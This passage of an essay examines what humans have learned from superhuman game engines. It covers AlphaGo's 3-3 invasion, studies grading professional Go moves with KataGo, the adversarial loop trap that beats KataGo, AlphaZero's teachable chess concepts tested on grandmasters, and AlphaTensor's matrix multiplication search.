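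Later Go networks also had difficulty with ladders. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether trained networks contain information about them. The researchers froze each network, attached a small new output, and trained only that output to predict whether the fleeing stones would escape. The output could succeed only if the frozen network already represented ladders. On 166,500 test patterns, networks of the usual type did poorly, and networks with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, did considerably better.

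### How much is in the network and how much in the search

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it used search. Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it play whichever move it gave the highest probability. It was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, a gap so large that the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

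AlphaGo Zero's network guided its search by selecting which moves to examine and estimating how good the resulting positions were. This made the search much more effective than that of Crazy Stone, which combined tree search with knowledge that people had programmed in. Silver and Hassabis put Crazy Stone at about 1,900 on the same scale. Computing power alone therefore does not account for most of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

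The test without search also leaves out one of the two things the network learned to predict, its estimate $v$ of who is winning, because the player just takes the most probable move. A fairer test would use the network to rate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best rating, which is one step of lookahead.

Training blurs the division further, because the network's probabilities are a compressed record of earlier searches. AlphaGo Zero's network favours a new joseki before any search because thousands of earlier searches favoured those moves. This is encouraging evidence of knowledge, since the preference is general enough to apply in positions the program has never searched, although human players can't learn from it why the moves are good.

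### The early 3-3 invasion

The best-known idea that professionals took from AlphaGo is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection on the third line from both edges of a corner. If an opponent holds the corner with a single stone, a player can invade at this point and live. Professionals had long disapproved of doing this early in the game because the invader gets a small corner while the opponent gets a wall facing the rest of the board.

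AlphaGo invaded early anyway but left out the final exchanges. In the textbook version, as Baker and Fan show, the invader finishes by securing the corner with moves along the second line, and the opponent's replies complete the wall. The diagram marks four stones from this stage, at C2, D2, E2 and F3. Without these exchanges, AlphaGo's corner was slightly less safe, but AlphaGo could still run out along the side or complete the sequence later, and the opponent's wall stayed unfinished. AlphaGo had taken territory and given the opponent only moderate influence.

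Each move in AlphaGo's version was already in the textbook, but the timing and the choice to stop early were new to most professionals. People could explain the reason for it, which made it easy to adopt. When Baker and Fan wrote in April 2017, at least one professional had already tried it in an official game. They also describe a variation in a complicated joseki called the Magic Sword, where AlphaGo gave its opponent a powerful wall and then treated the wall as a target. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok played that line in a tournament and won.

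Baker and Fan published six months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, and the AlphaGo they describe had first trained on human data. Professionals therefore learned the early 3-3 invasion from a program that combined human games with self-play. AlphaGo Zero also came to play the invasion often without training on human games, which suggests that self-play was enough to find its value.

### Seventy years of professional moves

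Players can adopt a fashionable opening without playing better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for improvement in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They examined the first 60 moves of each game, where learning from AI seemed most concentrated.

To grade a move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each:

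$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

The win rates are percentages. If KataGo's choice leads to a 52% chance of winning and the professional's to 49%, the professional scores 97.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of its first new move, meaning the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. A game whose first new move is move 8 scores 52, and one whose first new move is move 15 scores 45. More than half of these new moves came before move 10.

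Quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty rose too, although the growing database makes it harder each year to play something unrecorded. Shin and colleagues then estimated how the two were related, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game:

$$\text{quality} = 0.598\,A - 0.608\,N + 0.515\,(A \times N) + \text{other terms}$$

Here $A$ is 1 for moves played after superhuman AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and $N$ is 1 for a game's first unrecorded move. Before AI, which was most of the period, such a move was on average a small mistake, scoring 0.608 points lower than a comparable ordinary move. After AI, the difference was −0.608 + 0.515 = −0.093, so new moves were nearly as good as ordinary ones.

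The study's title claims somewhat more than these figures support. Ordinary moves also improved, by 0.598 points. Only one move per game counts as new, so the extra 0.515 points on that move, spread over 60 moves, adds less than 0.01 to the average. Almost all the measured improvement therefore came from ordinary moves. New moves could still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that modern players handle better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

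Perhaps the professionals had only memorised what the engines played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had left the record, so a player could hardly have memorised the exact position. Quality rose there as well.
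- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be of no use. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from AI games to the database, dated just before the arrival of superhuman AI, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

Together these results make pure memorisation unlikely. The evidence from middle positions is the strongest because it resembles the test Schut and colleagues use for a concept, which is whether the concept helps someone with a task they haven't seen. Removing KataGo's top-ranked move is a weaker check because a player could have memorised KataGo's second-ranked move or another engine's top-ranked move.

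### Grading people with an engine

This study uses KataGo to judge how good a move is, but according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train daily with programs like KataGo and reproduce the moves they suggest. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts the share of moves matching AI suggestions at 37.5% for Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, against an average of 28.5%. If the programs have a mistaken preference and players copy it, the players' scores go up. The memorisation tests that measured quality have the same problem, because KataGo graded the moves in them too.

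The result still has some value despite the circularity, because KataGo is far stronger than the players it graded and its evaluation of a human opening is usually the best available. But the study measures how far people moved towards the engines' evaluations, which is the same as improvement only where those evaluations are right.

The size of the effect is also open to dispute. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), by a competitive Go player who uses AI for practice, argues that the data point to a minimal effect on human performance. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move could add up, since a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. But KataGo's win rates reflect how well KataGo would play on from a position. It can turn a two-point lead into a win far more reliably than a person can, so a gain in its win rate may be worth much less between two humans.

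The timing is less clear than Shin and colleagues' flat line before 2016 suggests. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure they call tension. Tension is high when many groups and disputed areas depend on each other, so that one move can affect several of them. Professional play became more tense and closer to how engines play. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, so general improvement doesn't explain the rise.

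But the increase began around 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues report that those programs had reached only strong amateur level, so professionals are unlikely to have learned from them, and some of the change probably has another cause. Cerioli and colleagues also rely on KataGo to estimate which player will own each point, although they checked those estimates against another engine, Leela Zero.

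Games against an engine avoid the grading problem because the rules decide the winner. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first, and later said that KataGo's third move had been completely unexpected and had undone his preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points after choosing a long joseki that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

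The conditions favoured Shin Jin-seo. He started with a two-stone handicap, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates is worth a lead of about 17 points. He also had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turn. The match shows that the best human can win two games out of three against a very strong engine when he starts about 17 points ahead. It does not show how much he owed to studying with AI, because no professional from before 2016 played KataGo on these terms.

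### What the engines failed to see

KataGo learns from self-play with tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed on their website *Adversarial policies in Go* that, despite its strong results, KataGo does not know everything a good amateur knows.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary loses to amateurs, but Wang and colleagues report that it won 97.3% of its games against a KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations, or "visits", per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

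To set the trap, the adversary creates a small group that looks dead and gets KataGo to surround it with a loop of connected stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the loop from outside. A group dies when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it, and KataGo does not detect that this is about to happen to the loop. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% at move 254 and lost the group at move 273. In another, KataGo could have saved the group until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

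Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to exploit the weakness and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback*. The method also worked against several other leading engines. Searching for longer did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues published positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits. Lookahead corrects small errors in a network's evaluation, but when the network rates a dying group as almost certainly safe, the search tends not to examine the moves that would kill it.

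Tseng and colleagues tried three defences and trained new attackers against each one.

| KataGo-style program | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained partly on positions from the attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Network trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Network built as a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

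The defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained against. KataGo's developer added hand-written loop positions to a small fraction of its self-play games, and the improved network stopped losing to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary to win with a slightly different loop. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The variations look almost the same to a person, and someone who understands one loop can handle them all. The programs seem to have learned particular shapes without learning the general rule.

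KataGo's developer had suspected that the type of network caused this weakness. Most Go engines use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on a large loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore built the transformer version. It reached the level of top humans but still lost to the loop, so convolution alone cannot be the cause.

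They now consider self-play a likely cause, though a general limitation of deep learning remains possible. A program that plays only copies of itself encounters only the positions those copies create. Because neither side tries to build a loop, neither learns to defend against one, and both can misjudge the same groups as safe without ever losing a game because of it. The random noise in training doesn't solve this, because it can introduce one odd move but not the hundred or more coordinated moves the trap requires.

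The blind spot has little bearing on the 3-3 invasion or on Shin and colleagues' grades, since large loops are rare in ordinary games and take far more than 60 moves to develop. But it does limit what superhuman results can establish. AlphaGo Zero's wins showed that its methods beat the opponents it met, and its joseki showed that it had found good moves absent from the human record, but neither could show that it had found everything humans had already recorded. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might produce the loop attack and so teach a program to defend against it.

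## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess from self-play without human games, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, so all its network's chess knowledge came from reinforcement learning and search. It is harder to find out which parts of that knowledge people lacked, because the network stores it as numerical weights, without explanations.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

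A network processes a chess position in layers, and each layer turns the position into a long list of numbers, its activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether these lists contain human ideas, such as a player still having both bishops. For each idea, they trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. They used up to 100,000 positions and, as in the test for ladders in Go networks, left the network unchanged.

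Many probes were accurate on new positions, and they were much more accurate when reading the trained network than when reading the raw board or an untrained network. For many concepts, accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win using only the difference in the two sides' pieces. After 128,000 steps, the weight given to each type of piece was close to the value people commonly use, with a queen worth about nine pawns.

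AlphaZero rediscovered a good deal of human chess knowledge. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show only a correlation, so AlphaZero may not use every idea that a probe can detect.

The probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers. The researchers also used an automatic method to break the activations into recurring patterns, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Those layers might contain chess ideas that people lack, but they might also just select a move, or hold familiar ideas in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

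In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a different grandmaster-level network. They could detect human ideas with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Accuracy also fell by 10–20% in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Some of what looked like general ideas therefore probably depended on familiar openings.

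### Finding concepts without naming them

People had already learned from AlphaZero by studying its games. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) mentions one lesson that chess masters drew, the "march of the rook's pawn", in which a pawn at the edge of the board advances to h6 to restrict the enemy king. Schut and colleagues argue that this way of learning is biased towards what people already know how to see. They wanted a method that could find concepts no one had named yet.

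They represent a concept as a *concept vector*, a list of weights with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying and adding, as a probe does, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. A probe gets its weights from human labels, while a concept vector gets them from AlphaZero's own choices:

1. The researchers collect positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program prefer different moves. The versions differ by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one should take about 61% of the points between them. Whatever separates them is something AlphaZero learned late in training.
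2. They run the tree search and record the activations along the line of play it prefers. They do the same for lines it rated lower, including some that branch off from the preferred line a move or two later.
3. They look for the simplest vector that scores the preferred line higher at every step.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

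where $v$ is the concept vector, $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the list for a rejected line. The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so that the vector leaves out activations irrelevant to the concept. The problem is convex, which means that a computer cannot get stuck on a solution that only looks best locally. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working version also has to demand some minimum difference between the lines.

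Suppose a layer has only three activations and the minimum difference is 1. At one step, the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (0.5, 0.5, 0), and at the next step by (−0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The smallest vector that meets the minimum at both steps is (0, 2, 0), which gives a difference of 1 each time. It puts all its weight on the second activation, which was higher at both steps, and none on the first, which was higher at one step and lower at the other.

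When a plan is good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also exclude pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The method produces many vectors, and most are of no interest. Layer 19, where the researchers found many of their vectors, has 16,384 activations, and a vector has one weight for each. Because there are far more weights to set than comparisons to satisfy, some vector will almost always fit, whether or not it represents anything. The evidence that a vector represents a concept therefore has to come from the filters applied afterward.

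### The teachability filter

To test whether a vector represents something useful, Schut and colleagues collect its *prototypes*, further positions in which the vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. They split these randomly into a teaching set and a test set. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They train it on the teaching set to bring its move probabilities closer to the final version's, then evaluate it on the test set.

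The 20% limit matters because a student that already agreed with the teacher could not show that it had learned anything. According to Schut and colleagues, choosing the student this way removed 97.6% of the concepts.

As a control, other copies of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less on the concept's test positions. In 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students taught a concept reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more than the control students on random test positions, so the prototypes may teach good chess in general as well as one specific idea.

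This filter does not test whether a concept is new to humans. The published example uses a student from 16,000 training steps. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the study by McGrath and colleagues, judged that AlphaZero had only a crude understanding of piece values at the same point in the training run they studied. Such a student could learn a great deal that every club player knows.

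### The novelty filter

Schut and colleagues judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games by grandmasters. They took 17,184 positions from each source, ran them all through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent patterns in the activations, a number called the rank. If one position's activations are the sum of two others', that position does not increase the rank.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
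|---|---|---|
| The board itself | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23, which helps choose moves | 6,544 | 6,771 |

At layer 19, the network's representations of AlphaZero's games have about 5% more independent patterns than those of human games, a difference of 412. The board positions are no more varied, so the difference arises inside the network. Schut and colleagues informally treat the number of independent patterns, called the rank, as a proxy for the number of concepts, but the extra patterns need not correspond one-to-one with chess ideas.

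They then score each concept vector separately. From each set of games they extract a basis, a list of independent patterns, and try to rebuild the vector from the first $k$ of them:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error}_{\text{human}}(k) - \text{error}_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

If the patterns from human games leave an error of 0.30 and those from AlphaZero's games leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. A concept passes if its score is positive for every value of $k$ the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first one. Together, the filters keep about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

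The comparison's weak point is that both sets of patterns come from AlphaZero's network. Running a grandmaster's game through the network shows how AlphaZero responds to the positions, which may have little to do with what the grandmaster was thinking. The network also trained on AlphaZero's own games, so it may make finer distinctions between positions from those games, which alone could raise the rank. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's patterns.

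Recorded games also don't contain everything that players know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but never reach a position that calls for it. The filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, as AlphaZero's network represents them, which is weaker than showing that no human knew it. A stronger test would repeat the comparison in a network trained to predict human moves, like the one McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built, or search databases for human games that used the same plan.

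### A bishop move that invites a pawn forward

One of the puzzles illustrates a surviving concept. At move 9, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose 9.Be3, which puts the bishop on e3 (column e, row 3), a natural square near the centre.

AlphaZero instead played 9.Bg5, inviting Black to attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that the black pawn is on h6, so White has in effect given Black a free move.

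AlphaZero's search shows why it advances the pawn. In the main line, Black castles, moving the king to the side where the pawn has advanced. The players exchange knights, and White's queen lands in the centre. Black's remaining knight then moves away, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White captures the bishop.

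White has given up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Schut and colleagues explain that White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king many moves later. A grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, then solved two of four new ones afterwards.

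The link between the two puzzles is hard to identify, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may be unclear. They describe the concept as involving the use of an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's pieces and prevent counterplay, which would cover much of good chess. They also mapped how it relates to concepts that people have named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which are just as general.

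### The scores

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, names the study's four participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without knowing which puzzles shared a concept. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and in the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation at any stage.

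| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

Adding up the published scores gives 13 of 52 correct (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after. The last row has a small inconsistency. Its 7 of 15 is 47%, but the preprint's 44% fits 7 of 16, and the 2025 version still lists this player's gain as 6 percentage points.

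Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, but the standard error looks too small. The smallest value consistent with these counts and this average is about 0.32. With that standard error, a gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence would be much weaker. In a cruder check that ignores the size of the changes, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

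Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. Later papers sometimes omit this caveat. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the work as having identified "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

### Why the scores might have risen

The study with grandmasters had no control group, so higher scores on the second test could come from learning a concept or from getting used to the exercise. The students in the teachability test had a control group, and the same design would work for people, with some grandmasters studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two tests. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also affect the scores. The researchers assigned puzzles to the phases at random, but each phase had four puzzles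 per concept, so one easy puzzle can change a concept's score by 25 percentage points.

Schut and colleagues raise the possibility of priming. After seeing AlphaZero play something odd in a dozen solutions, a player may start to distrust the natural move and look for an odd one. They reply that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas and so are arguably less susceptible. This is plausible, but the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that even a world-class player would not ordinarily consider AlphaZero's moves. A general hint to consider less natural moves could therefore have helped a lot.

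In this study, an answer is correct if it matches AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero's preferences can be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the results in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. One run gave the two replies probabilities of 5.5% and 89.2%, while another gave them 92.8% and 2.0%. In such a position, a grandmaster could lose a point for choosing an equally good move, or gain one by learning which move AlphaZero favors. Leaving out lines with similar ratings should reduce the problem, and a different strong engine, such as Stockfish, could check every solution.

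The best move in theory can also be a poor choice for a person. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero trained to play optimally, while human players can exploit an opponent's limited time, strength or energy. Barthelemy (2025) found in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that engines often recommend sequences too difficult for most players, particularly non-experts.

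*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions how much the grandmasters learned. Its main objection is that they may have missed moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, even when they knew the ideas involved. The bishop puzzle fits this account. Any strong player knows about provoking a pawn move, but seeing that it works here requires finding a queen sacrifice nine single moves deep.

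Calculation could well explain the low scores in the first phase, but it explains the rise less well, because nobody becomes a much better calculator by studying a dozen solutions. Examples can, however, teach a player which lines are worth calculating, and that is a large part of a chess concept's purpose. The teachability test also gives some evidence that the knowledge does not lie entirely in the search, because the student learned to match the move probabilities that AlphaZero's network produces before any search begins.

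An independent replication would resolve more than further argument about four players' results. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues could not release the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy reasons. But they published the puzzles, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, could supply new concepts. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the study as pioneering and notes that few others have used such programs' knowledge to teach people.

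### Known ideas in unfamiliar positions

Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's concepts often combine and apply known chess ideas in ways that depart from human principles. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The unfamiliar part is provoking the weakness to make the sacrifice work, at a point when most players would develop a piece.

By the three strengths of novelty, such a concept is new to AlphaZero and may be new to humans as a combination. Its parts are not new, at least if the standard themes of chess teaching count as known. In Boden's terms, the concept is combinational or exploratory.

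A new link between familiar ideas can still be real knowledge. A doctor may know a drug and a disease for years without knowing that the drug treats the disease. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in this kind of link. Players learn early which ideas belong in which positions, and then seldom consider the others. AlphaZero built its own links from the results of its games. For instance, it puts less emphasis on the value of pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The early 3-3 invasion in Go was similar, as its moves were in the textbooks but the timing was new.

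Schut and colleagues add that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) develops this into a general proposal to coin words for machine concepts. The argument is partly right, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to refute, because any description that sounds familiar can be attributed to the limits of language rather than to a familiar concept.

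Language models make it possible to test the proposal. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught models new words for particular ways of answering, then asked the models what the words meant. Some definitions looked odd or unrelated to human readers, but putting them in a prompt reliably made the model answer in the intended way.

Some machine concepts may be impossible for people to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts that people can grasp with effort from "alien concepts", which have no workable translation into human terms. The chess study could hardly have found alien concepts, because it kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples and then tested people on them in the same way. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how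 much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### Stricter tests of a concept

Matching AlphaZero's move is indirect evidence that a player has grasped a concept, since the player can find the move for other reasons. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person studies examples of a "superhuman chess concept" and then predicts which new positions contain it. Being primed to expect something strange would help much less on this test, because that expectation alone would not let a player tell one concept's positions from another's.

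Press and Golubev built a test of this kind for explanations in words. They showed a language model four positions in which a good move had kept an advantage and four that followed from a worse move. The model then wrote rules, as short programs, to tell the two groups apart. The researchers tried each rule on 24 new positions, including eight near misses in which play began with the good move but a later error lost the advantage. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any group.

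Testing rules against near misses exposes those that fit by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true of a near miss. Across 100 starting positions, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when the researchers asked it for rules directly, and 29.6% when it could choose from general rules it had earlier developed and tested on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 61% of 232 judgements (uncertainty range 50% to 72%).

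Most of these rules use ordinary chess ideas, such as having more pieces or a safer king. Their low scores show that they explain only part of why an engine's move is good. The rest is not necessarily superhuman knowledge, because much of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong familiar idea. Picking, in hindsight, the best rule that any of eight models had offered for each position raised the average score to 66%.

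Schut and colleagues found each concept vector using lines of play that branch off late, but they chose the prototypes because the vector already fitted them. The vectors could also be tested on whether they track a plan during play. If a vector represents a real plan, its score should be high while the plan is working and drop when one weak move ruins it.

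## AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication algorithms

Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is a cleaner test than chess, where the evidence depends on four grandmasters and a few dozen puzzles. Anyone can check a multiplication method with algebra and compare any claim of novelty with the best known methods, which mathematicians have recorded for more than fifty years. In 2022, DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that searches for methods with fewer multiplications.

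### Seven multiplications instead of eight

To multiply two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$, the school method combines each row of $A$ with each column of $B$. The top-right entry of the answer, for example, is $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. There are four entries with two multiplications each, which makes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) write out in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*:

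$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
p_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & p_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})
\end{aligned}$$

Adding $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The middle terms cancel and leave the top-right entry. The other three entries are also sums and differences of these products.

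Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs 4, so it doesn't help with 2×2 matrices of small numbers. It saves work on large matrices, which a computer can cut into four blocks each, treating the blocks as the entries. Multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them, and each of the seven block multiplications can use the same method again. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds take $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion.

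Two rounds are enough for 4×4 matrices and use $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64. A method works on blocks only if it never swaps the order of the factors in a product, because $AB$ and $BA$ are usually different for matrices. Among methods that meet this condition, 49 was still the record when DeepMind built AlphaTensor.

### A game for one player

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for a matrix multiplication method into a game. The game starts from a three-dimensional table in which the number at position $(i,j,k)$ is how many copies of the product $a_i b_j$ must still be added to the output $c_k$. For 2×2 matrices, the table has 4×4×4 cells. Eight contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the school method, and the rest contain 0.

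Each move adds one multiplication to the method. The player chooses a weighted sum of entries from $A$, a weighted sum of entries from $B$, and the outputs that receive their product. The game then subtracts what this multiplication supplies:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - u \otimes v \otimes w$$

Here $S_t$ is the table after move $t$, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ list the weights on the entries of $A$, the entries of $B$ and the outputs. Reaching a table of all zeros proves that the moves form a correct method, with one multiplication per move.

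A good move can leave more cells to clear than there were before. Strassen's $p_1$ contributes to two outputs, $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$. Playing it first clears one of the eight 1s but puts non-zero numbers into three empty cells, which leaves ten to clear. A program that cleared as many cells as it could at every turn would never start with $p_1$. AlphaTensor instead has a network that estimates how many more moves a table will need, much as AlphaZero's network estimates who will win.

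The reward is −1 for every move, so a method with 49 multiplications scores −49 and one with 47 scores −47. A game that reaches the move limit with nonzero numbers still in the table gets a further penalty. The reward does not depend on whether a method resembles a human one.

Fawzi and colleagues had to change AlphaZero in two ways. Most versions of the game offer more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, so the tree search considers only a small sample that the network proposes. The search also rates a table by the better outcomes the network predicts rather than by the average. This would be risky against an opponent, but the game has only one player, and a single excellent game is enough.

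### Training on random puzzles

Google DeepMind (2022) stated that AlphaTensor began training without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. It did have five million solved examples to copy, but the researchers generated them by choosing random moves and adding them up to get a table. This is easy, whereas finding the moves that clear a given table is very hard.

The puzzles made up 90% of the data at the start of training. After 10,000 of the 600,000 training steps, their share fell to 25%, while 70% came from AlphaTensor's own games and 5% from a store of its best games. AlphaTensor therefore learned partly by imitating examples, but no human had produced them.

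Fawzi and colleagues repeated the search for 4×4 methods in ordinary arithmetic, removing one component at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version of AlphaTensor | Fewest multiplications found |
|---|---|
| Without random puzzles | 64 |
| Without training on its own games | 60 |
| Without restating the problem in different coordinates | 58 |
| Complete | 49 |

AlphaTensor did no better than the standard method without the puzzles, and saved only four multiplications without reinforcement learning. This is more direct evidence for the role of reinforcement learning than anyone has published for move 37, but it concerns an algorithm that uses 49 multiplications, a count Strassen's method had already achieved.

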